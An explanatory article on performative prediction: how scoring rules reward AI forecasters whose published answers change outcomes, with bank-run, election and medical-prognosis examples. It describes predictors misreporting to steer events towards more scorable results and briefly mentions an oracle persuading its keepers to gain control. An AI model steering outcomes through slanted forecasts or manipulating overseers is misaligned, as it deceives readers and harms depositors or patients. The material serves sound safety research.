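# Setting objectives for predictive AI systems whose answers influence the people who read them

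## How an answer can change the outcome it predicts

A predictor is an AI system that only answers questions about what is or will be the case, such as how likely a bank is to fail this year. Forecasts about people often affect the outcome because those people can hear them, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains. If depositors read that their bank will probably fail, some of them withdraw their money, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts.

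An answer can make the outcome it predicts more likely or less likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that reports an empty road has the opposite effect, because drivers switch to that road and fill it.

When designers train a predictor on its own record, the influence becomes part of a loop:

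1. A person asks the predictor a question, for instance how likely a named bank is to suffer a run (a rush of depositors to withdraw their money) this month.
2. The predictor returns an answer, usually a probability.
3. The reader, who may be one person or a whole public, sees the answer and acts on it.
4. The run happens or fails to happen, partly because of what readers did.
5. A scoring procedure compares the answer with the outcome, and training adjusts the system towards answers that score better.

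When readers can influence the event, the score depends both on how well the predictor foresaw the event and on how its answer changed it, and the scoring procedure does not separate the two.

### Why build a system that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) raises the concern that an AI far more capable than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. It examines a design called Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Such a system does not move money or operate machinery, so it has fewer ways to do damage, and a person decides what to do with each answer. Bostrom returned to oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also argues that an oracle could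 be safer because it does not autonomously pursue goals, and that it could still be useful for many purposes.

The 2012 paper warned that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) identifies the central one, which is that even a perfectly confined system can affect the world through its answers. Its concern was a very capable oracle that tricks or persuades its keepers into giving it more control. In the bank example, a single number in a newspaper can start a run, whether or not the system that produced it is trying to escape its confinement.

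AI forecasters are already good enough for people to pay for their answers. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions about topics such as limits on data-centre building and the price of Brent crude oil. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and a four-month contest does not test forecasts over several years.

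One bot's entry among hundreds probably has no effect on the price of oil, but forecasts sold to people who trade on them may. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, guesses that AI forecasting already has a small effect on financial markets, because his customers use it in trading decisions. This is a seller's guess, not a measurement, but it describes the third and fourth steps of the loop in a working business.

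### How to score a probability

To train a predictor, designers need a score that rises as its answers get better. For probabilities, they normally use a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster reports a list of probabilities p, one for each possible outcome, but believes the probabilities are q. S(p, i) is the score for reporting p when outcome i happens, and S(p, q) is the score the forecaster expects for reporting p, given its beliefs. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

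One such rule is the quadratic score,

S(p, i) = 2p_i − ||p||²,

where p_i is the probability reported for the outcome that happened and ||p||² is the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Take a forecaster who believes that a run has probability 0.8. An honest report of 0.8 earns 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if the run happens and 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 if it does not, which makes 0.68 on average. Shading the report down to 0.7 lowers the average to 0.66. Exaggerating to 1 lowers it to 0.60.

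A forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. If p is the reported distribution and q is the believed one, the expected score is 2p·q − ||p||², where p·q is the sum of each reported probability times the corresponding believed probability. This equals ||q||² − ||p − q||². The report appears only in the second term, which penalizes the distance between report and belief and is zero only when p = q.

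The logarithmic score, S(p, i) = log p_i, is also strictly proper. Its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit, so a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

Both results assume that q stays fixed as the forecaster varies p. If announcing p changes q, then ||q||² is no longer a constant outside the forecaster's control, and the proof that honest forecasting is optimal fails.

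### The reaction function

When an answer can change the outcome it predicts, the outcome's probabilities depend on what the predictor announces. The reaction function f describes this dependence, with f(p) giving the probabilities that hold after the predictor announces p. For a yes-or-no question, p and f(p) are each a single number between 0 and 1. If nobody reacts, f is constant, and the problem reduces to ordinary forecasting.

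Oesterheld and colleagues define f by what the forecaster believes would follow each announcement. A sufficiently capable forecaster's beliefs match the facts, so the difference between believed and actual effects matters little. The researchers also assume that the forecaster knows f and that the people asking do not. This is reasonable for an AI system that has read a great deal about how people behave, and it means that the people asking cannot simply adjust the answer to account for its effect on the outcome.

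A fixed point, also called a self-fulfilling or self-consistent prediction, is a prediction that is still correct after it is announced, so that f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because, if f(p) can be far from p, a reader who sees "30 per cent" learns little about the real risk, which the announcement may have pushed to 10 or 70 per cent.

### Can a public prediction of a social event be correct?

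Economists have long asked whether fixed points exist at all. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, was pessimistic in his 1928 thesis. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument, any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. Morgenstern thought predictions about society in general had this problem, unlike predictions about nature. The philosopher Karl Popper, who had a similar doubt, called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that Oedipus fulfils by trying to escape it. He believed that social scientists' pronouncements lose their objectivity because they affect society.

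The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, gives his definition as a false view of a situation that leads to behaviour which makes the view come true. Merton illustrated it with a run on a fictitious bank. His term is narrower than "fixed point" because the belief must start out false, whereas a fixed point only has to be right after everybody has heard it.

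Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, replied to Morgenstern mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Private predictions don't affect the outcome. For public ones, the three economists showed that a correct prediction exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

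When the prediction is a single number p between 0 and 1, the proof is short. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by observing that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil or leaving the square. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from the set of probability distributions into itself leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

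The theorem is sound, and later debate has been about whether real societies meet its condition. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the proofs have survived several attacks on their logic and mathematics, but that some critics think continuous reactions are so unlike social life that the result rarely applies. Reactions can be abrupt, as when a published risk passes a threshold that obliges a regulator to step in. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of an exchange economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

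Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the continuity condition by letting the predictor randomise. Suppose any announced risk of 0.5 or more triggers a rescue that always saves the bank, and any lower figure leads to a run. No single announcement is correct. But if a predictor announces 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half, its forecasts average 0.495, and a run follows in half of the cases. The average forecast nearly matches the frequency of runs, and the gap shrinks as 0.49 is moved closer to 0.50.

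Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such predictors without knowing how people react, by making predictions and observing what happens. The proof also shows that for many kinds of test, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The guarantee concerns averages, possibly taken within many groups of cases. In the rescue example, a run still follows every forecast of 0.49, so the guarantee is little help to a depositor who reads only one forecast.

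### A bank run with three correct answers

Existence also leaves open how many correct answers there are. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

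The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6, for example, the middle bracket is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the product is zero and f(0.6) = 0.6. At 0.3 the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. Their product is 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so f(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246. An announcement of 30 per cent therefore overstates the risk readers face after hearing it, which is 24.6 per cent.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability after the announcement |
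| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

Suppose the newspaper tries to correct itself by publishing the new probability each time, and readers respond to every new figure in the same way. A forecast that starts at 0.3 would move to 0.246 and keep falling towards 0.1, while one that starts at 0.75 would rise towards 0.9. The forecast would stay at 0.6 only if the newspaper published exactly that figure, because corrections to a slightly higher or lower one would move it further away.

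There is guaranteed to be exactly one correct answer if f maps any two announcements to probabilities that are closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The bank's depositors react too strongly to meet this condition, because near 0.6 a small rise in the announced risk produces a rise in the actual risk about 1.2 times as large.

### Informing a reader and choosing for effect

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that the problem is how an oracle's answer is selected, not that it influences people, since people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore moved, by its answer. Any of the answers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would prove accurate, so the choice among them must depend on something other than accuracy, and that choice greatly affects whether the bank survives.

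The answer alone does not show how the predictor arrived at it. Two predictors could both announce 0.1. One starts from the risk if readers heard nothing, say 0.2, and adjusts for their reaction until the figure stops changing. The other compares the three accurate answers and picks 0.1 because it prefers the outcome that answer leads to. In both cases, depositors see the same number and no bank run follows. On another question, the second predictor may prefer an outcome that its readers would hate, and its answer would look just as accurate.

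Depositors would arguably want a predictor to pick 0.1 for exactly that reason. Oesterheld and colleagues also write that a very capable oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all but, failing that, should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Someone would then have to specify what "good" means, because an accuracy score does not define it.

The system's literal objective is a high expected score, but its designers wanted answers that help readers decide well. When answers have no influence, the two objectives stay close, because readers need honest probabilities to decide sensibly. In the bank example, they differ. Under the quadratic score, an announcement of 0.1 followed by no run earns 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98, and so does an announcement of 0.9 followed by a run. The score does not include the depositors' savings. The announcement with the highest expected score,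 once its own effect is counted, is also not one of the three accurate ones.

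## Why accuracy scores reward steering the outcome

Under the quadratic score, the newspaper's AI does best by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. Oesterheld and colleagues don't include this result in their example, but it follows from using their reaction function f to compute S(p, f(p)), the expected score for announcing p when the outcome then has the probabilities f(p).

An announcement of 0.9 scores 0.98 if a run follows and −0.62 if none does. A run follows nine times in ten, so the average score is 0.82. An announcement of 0.1 also averages 0.82, and 0.6 averages 0.52. An announcement of 1 scores 1 if a run follows and −1 if none does. Depositors who read it start a run with probability 0.946, so its average score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, which is higher than the average for any of the three correct announcements.

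| Announced probability of a run | Probability after the announcement | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 | −∞ |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score (here with natural logarithms) rules out an announcement of 1 because its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited. The best-scoring report is about 0.97, and a run then follows with probability 0.94. This protection is fragile because an infinite loss is awkward to train on. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast, puts a floor under the probabilities in its logarithmic score and acknowledges that the floored version is not exactly proper. With an illustrative floor of 0.01,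 announcing a certain run would score −0.249, again beating every other report.

The correct answers, 0.1 and 0.9, score equally under both rules. The predictor steers depositors towards a run only because of how they respond to extreme forecasts. A forecast that a run is certain has a 5.4 per cent chance of being wrong, while a forecast that a run is impossible has an 8.1 per cent chance. If depositors had responded a little more dependably to reassurance, the same predictor would have protected the bank.

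### Accuracy and predictability

The formula for the expected quadratic score shows where the extra points come from. With f(p) in place of the fixed belief q, it becomes

S(p, f(p)) = ||f(p)||² − ||p − f(p)||².

The term ||f(p)||² measures how predictable the outcome is once readers have reacted, and it is largest when one outcome is certain. Moving the announcement from 0.9 to 1 raises predictability from 0.82 to 0.898 and the penalty for misreporting from 0 to 0.006. The predictor therefore scores higher with a slightly less accurate prediction, because the outcome has become more predictable.

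No strictly proper rule avoids this. Write G(q) for the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes q. For any one report, the expected score is an average of fixed payoffs, so its graph against q is a straight line. The honest forecaster always picks the report whose line is highest at its own q, and the upper edge of a family of different straight lines is a curve that bends upwards. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that this describes all proper rules. Each one has the form

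S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where G is convex (it bends upwards) and g is its slope, and the rule is strictly proper exactly when G has no flat stretches. A curve of this kind is highest at one of its ends. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, G is 0.5 for an even chance, 0.82 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty.

In ordinary forecasting, accuracy scores are useful because they reward the forecaster for finding out more about the event. A predictor that can influence the event can also raise its expected score by making the outcome more certain.

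For a yes-or-no question, the effect of a small change in the announcement is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where a dash marks a rate of change. The part with f(p) − p pulls the report towards the truth. The part with f′(p) is the reward for moving the outcome. At a correct answer the pull towards the truth is zero, so even a weak reward for influence goes unopposed. If the newspaper's AI announces 0.91 in place of 0.9, the actual risk becomes 0.906 and the expected score rises from 0.820 to 0.830. The penalty for the false part of the report is less than 0.0001, because it grows with the square of the error, whereas the benefit grows in direct proportion to the change.

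### Readers who follow a forecast and readers who resist it

Chan (2022) had already found this incentive in yes-or-no questions, using two simple models of how people respond, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Let b be the event's probability if nobody reacted to the forecast. In the drift model, a forecast of p moves the probability part of the way from b towards p, to f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, with α between 0 and 1. Inflation may work this way, since people who expect prices to rise buy early and push prices up.

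For the quadratic score, Chan solved for the best report. If α is below one half and nobody audits the forecaster, it is

b + α(2b − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. Take b = 0.7 and α = 0.25. The best report is 0.8, and the event then has probability 0.725. The forecaster overstates the risk by 7.5 percentage points and gains 0.01 in expected score over an honest 0.7. When α is above one half the expected score bends upwards in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1.

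In Chan's reversion model, a confident forecast pushes the outcome back towards an even chance. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win may stay at home. The formula is f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)b, where w = 4(p − 0.5)² measures how extreme the forecast is. Here the forecaster scores better by being underconfident. With b = 0.8, the forecast that stays correct once published is about 0.73, but the quadratic score is highest at about 0.68, after which the candidate wins with probability 0.76. The lower forecast keeps more supporters voting, which makes the result more predictable. Steering can therefore make forecasts underconfident or overconfident, depending on how readers react.

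Chan also added audits, which impose an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and b. A larger penalty moves the best report closer to b, but under a strictly proper scoring rule no finite penalty makes the two equal unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. In the model, the best report does equal b if the forecaster receives a constant fee and the audit supplies the whole incentive.

Auditing is hard to apply to a predictor. The auditor would need to know b, which is roughly what the user wanted the forecaster to find out, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The audit can also enforce the wrong number. In the election example, announcing b = 0.8 lowers the candidate's chance to 0.69, so a forecaster who complies with the audit gives the public a figure 11 points too high.

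### Why the best report is almost never the honest one

The mathematicians who developed scoring rules knew they were setting influence aside. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that a 1956 paper by John McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can affect the predicted event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption, call the report with the highest S(p, f(p)) performatively optimal, and ask how often such a report is also a fixed point.

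An accuracy score can reward an incorrect prediction even when there is only one correct answer, unlike in the bank run, which has three fixed points. Their Proposition 1 shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, and every fixed point p* that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, there is a reaction function for which p* is the only correct answer and yet some other report scores higher. Readers in this construction react weakly enough to guarantee a single correct answer.

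The proof begins with readers who make every announcement come true, so that f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, and because G bends upwards, some report p′ scores higher than p*. The proof then has readers lean slightly towards p*, with f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp* for a small α. Now only p* is honest, but the score of p′ has barely changed, so it is still higher than the score of p*. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.1 under the quadratic score, the honest report has an expected score of 0.52. Announcing 1 produces the event with probability 0.96 and has an expected score of 0.92.

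Theorem 2 concerns how common such cases are. Suppose the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves. Then, with probability one, no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both correct and performatively optimal. For a yes-or-no question, a small change to a correct answer p changes the expected score at a rate of f′(p)g(p), which must be zero if p is optimal. It is zero only if readers don't react to small changes at p, or if p is the minimum of G, which is 0.5 for the quadratic score. A random smooth curve almost never meets either condition at a correct answer.

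The theorem does not cover announcements of certainty, which can be both correct and optimal (for example, if announcing a run always caused one). It also gives zero probability to questions that nobody reacts to, because a flat reaction function has f′(p) = 0 everywhere. The honest report is still the best one for those questions, which may be most of what people ask a forecaster.

An accuracy score ranks one answer highest even when no answer is correct. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens, so every forecast is wrong. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast is exactly 0.5, which scores 0.50. With that forecast, officials do nothing and the outbreak happens. A forecast of 0.51 would have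 prevented the outbreak by triggering distancing, but it scores only 0.48.

### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues put a ceiling on the dishonesty of a performatively optimal report:

||p − f(p)|| ≤ L_f L_G / γ.

- ||p − f(p)|| is the distance between the reported probabilities and the ones that hold after the report. For a yes-or-no question it is √2 times the gap between the two probabilities.
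- L_f is the most that the outcome probabilities can move per unit of change in the announcement, so it measures the readers' sensitivity.
- L_G is the steepest slope of G, which is the most a predictor can gain per unit of movement towards certainty.
- γ is the least curvature of G, which determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows.

For a yes-or-no question, the bound comes from setting the derivative of the expected score with respect to the report p to zero. This gives p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), and replacing each factor on the right with its worst-case value gives the bound. Reports of 0 or 1 need a separate argument, but the same bound holds.

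For the quadratic score with n outcomes, L_G is 2√((n − 1)/n) and γ is 2, so the distance is at most L_f√((n − 1)/n). With two outcomes, the reported probability is therefore wrong by at most half of L_f. The logarithmic score's slope is unbounded, but its curvature increases with its slope, and the supplement by Oesterheld and colleagues derives a distance of at most about 0.316L_f. This corresponds to an error of at most about 0.22L_f in the reported probability, which is less than half the bound for the quadratic score.

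The researchers ran simulations to see how close the errors of optimal reports come to these ceilings. For two outcomes, they used straight-line reactions, f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), and varied both the correct answer p* and the readers' sensitivity α. The worst error equalled the ceiling for α up to 0.5. At α = 0.25, for instance, the quadratic score does worst when the correct answer is about 0.83. The highest-scoring report is then 1, and the event happens with probability 0.875.

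Above α = 0.5 the largest error shrinks, because the outcome follows the announcement so closely that almost anything the predictor says comes nearly true. Small errors are therefore poor evidence of honesty. The supplement illustrates this with a reaction function whose only fixed point is 0.8. Below that point, the outcome moves 0.97 for each unit of change in the announcement. The best report under the quadratic score is 0, which gives the event a probability of 0.024. A reader who checked the predictor's record would find it wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, although it had moved the event's probability about 78 points away from the only correct forecast. The researchers prove that, for any strictly proper rule, the distance between the best report and the only correct one can approach its maximum as sensitivity approaches 1.

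The five-outcome simulation used 1,000 random linear reaction functions. The researchers stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes, leaving 948. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1, so errors of this size would matter to many readers. The upper bound on the error was much looser than with two outcomes and exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average. The position of the fixed point affected the error slightly more than the readers' sensitivity did. Errors were larger when the fixed point, which is the correct forecast, was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

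These figures describe invented readers who are fairly suggestible. The reported averages imply a typical L_f of about 0.56, so a shift in the forecast can move the outcome by more than half as much. Few published forecasts have that much influence. As influence weakens, the error shrinks in proportion to L_f, and the reward for steering shrinks faster. In Chan's drift model with b = 0.7, cutting α from 0.25 to 0.025 lowers the gain from the best misreport from 0.01 to about 0.00005. Training noise could easily swamp an incentive that small. The theorems matter most for a predictor that many people trust, or for one whose reader controls the outcome.

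### Whether a better scoring rule would help

The ceiling depends on the ratio of slope to curvature in G, which designers can choose. For yes-or-no questions they can make it as small as they like. Theorem 5 uses an exponential rule that pays

e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not.

An honest report of probability p has expected score G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. The slope of G is e^(Kp) and its curvature is Ke^(Kp), so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K for every p. The reported probability is therefore wrong by at most L_f/K. If L_f is 1 and the designers want errors of at most one percentage point, they can set K = 100.

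However, such a rule barely penalizes errors at some probabilities. With K = 100, an error in reporting a true probability of two thirds is penalized about 17 million times as heavily as an equal error at a true probability of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that nobody could pay a human expert on such a scale, and that an AI trained on it might be much worse at forecasting probabilities near one half. Theorem 6 shows that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially, even among probabilities between a quarter and three quarters. For L_f = 1, the ratio must be at least 7 when the permitted error is one percentage point, and more than 10²⁰ when it is a tenth of a point.

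Experiments with much gentler rules suggest that the shape of a score affects what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same language model, GPT-OSS-120b, on five proper rules, with the same data and amount of training. All five reward the same honest forecast, but the resulting models differed. The model trained on the Brier score, which is equivalent to the quadratic score, was best at telling events that happened from events that did not. The one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated: its stated probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies. None of the five rules has stakes nearly as uneven as the exponential rule with K = 100, so we can only guess how that rule would affect a trained model.

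Even a rule that secures near-perfect accuracy does not make the predictor indifferent to the outcome. Under the exponential rule, the honest score rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the predictor scores more at the highest fixed point. In the bank example with K = 20, the best report is a 0.95 probability of a run, and a run then follows with probability 0.93. The error has fallen to about two percentage points, but a run is still very likely. Reversing the rule would favour the lowest fixed point, which suits depositors here, but it would still mean choosing an outcome for them.

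Every strictly proper scoring rule favors extreme fixed points. The supplement proves that if a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others scores higher. In the bank example, 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so it cannot score highest under any strictly proper rule. Whether 0.1 or 0.9 scores higher depends on the rule.

With three or more outcomes, designers can no longer guarantee even that reports will be accurate. Theorem 7 shows that for any given sensitivity L_f, there is a level of error below which no proper scoring rule can keep all performatively optimal reports. The proof relies on sideways movement, which is impossible with two outcomes because the forecasts lie on a line. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and G forms a curved surface above it, with contour lines like those on a map. A predictor can move its report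 sideways along a contour and lose little of its score. If readers respond by pushing the outcome uphill, towards a region where honest reports score higher, the false report scores better than an honest one would have.

The theorem rules out perfect accuracy but not fairly good accuracy. For weak influence, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013L_f, far below what the simulations found for the quadratic score. The true minimum error could be higher, and a scoring rule that came close to it might also require impractical stakes. Boeken and colleagues later proved a general impossibility result for classical scoring rules in a framework that does not restrict how the forecast affects the outcome.

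These results all concern a predictor that takes into account how its own report affects the outcome. Researchers call a report performatively stable if it scores best when the outcome probabilities it produces are held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, such a report is always a fixed point.

### The scores that developers use now

Developers already train forecasting models on the scores that these theorems cover. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward, −(p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score equals one plus twice this reward, so the same report maximises both. In the bank example, a model that maximised this reward would report that a run is certain.

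Training can reward steering only if the model answers before the outcome is settled. *AlphaBet* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* train on questions whose outcomes are already settled. The model's answer cannot change a past event, so f is constant and honest forecasting remains optimal. *FutureWorld* (2026) also uses the negative Brier reward but trains its agents on live questions, whose outcomes come after the forecast. A forecast could then affect its own score if somebody read it in time and acted on it.

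## Accurate answers that designers would not want

A hospital buys forecasts of patient survival to reduce deaths, and a bank regulator buys forecasts of bank survival to reduce runs. Accurate forecasts usually help with both. But even if designers found a scoring rule under which every published probability was correct, the score would not measure how a forecast affected the people it concerned. An accurate forecast can cause the harm it describes, and a warning can look like an error because the harm it prevented never occurred.

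### A prognosis that hides its own harm

Doctors use outcome prediction models to estimate, for instance, a patient's chance of living another six months. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. The paper's main example is hypothetical but uses realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.

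Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a worse prognosis and the centre stops treating them with radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped and still gives it to patients who get only the side effects.

To illustrate the effect on the model's record with invented figures, suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second. The model learned from years when every patient received radiotherapy, so it predicts survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

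| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths in both groups | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average quadratic score | 0.52 | 0.56 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model tells survivors from non-survivors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5. With only two groups, it equals the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing tumours. Before the change, both shares are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so it rises to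 0.71.

The model now appears to perform better, although twenty more patients have died. Its quadratic score also rises, even though its forecast for fast-growing tumours is now 20 percentage points too high. That error lowers the score by 0.08 for each patient in the group, but their deaths have become more predictable, which raises it by 0.16.

A calibration check would catch the error, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival and only 20 per cent of patients survived. Retraining the model on the new data would make it predict 20 per cent. That forecast would be exactly right for as long as the centre withheld treatment, and the centre would go on withholding it. A forecast of 51 per cent would have got these patients treated and saved 20 of them, but it has a worse expected quadratic score, 0.50 against 0.68 for the forecast of 20 per cent.

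van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of the result. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, which is a looser standard than a fixed point. They assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model splits patients into two groups, so that only one group's treatment changes. AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. That can happen because the group with the better prospects improved or because the other group got worse, and the earlier practice reveals which.

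| Patients whom doctors treat after deployment | Earlier practice | If AUC rises, deployment was | If AUC falls, deployment was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

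The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good validation study offers no protection. Some simulated deployments were harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and in some of these harmful deployments AUC rose by more than 0.1.

If a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated after deployment, then for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose its calibration when doctors start using it. A hospital that kept only the models that stayed calibrated would be keeping those that had no effect on outcomes.

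Doctors sometimes treat patients less aggressively because of a poor prognosis. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar, hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent. If the machines improve enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive ECMO.

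This obstacle to learning exists even when the prediction causes no deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes "operative" prophecies, which change only how the predicted outcome comes about. A patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment, and nobody can tell this death from one that treatment would have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the radiotherapy example, this would keep the estimate for fast-growing tumours near 40 per cent. The centre would still withhold treatment at that figure, so the change would not protect these patients.

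None of these papers measures how often models in use do this kind of damage. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing for it with trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would have looked fine in the radiotherapy case.

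### Warnings that look like mistakes

The opposite problem occurs when people act on a prediction and their action makes it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The hospital sees that a patient is at high risk, steps in and prevents the readmission.

Suppose that, without intervention, 100 patients each have an 80 per cent chance of readmission and another 100 each have a 20 per cent chance. A model identifies both groups correctly. Nurses visit everyone in the high-risk group, and its readmission rate falls to 20 per cent, which prevents 60 readmissions. But the two groups are now readmitted equally often, so the model's AUC drops from 0.8 to 0.5, no better than chance. Under a quadratic scoring rule, where higher scores are better, a prediction of 80 per cent has an expected score of −0.04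 if the nurses act on it and 0.68 if they ignore it.

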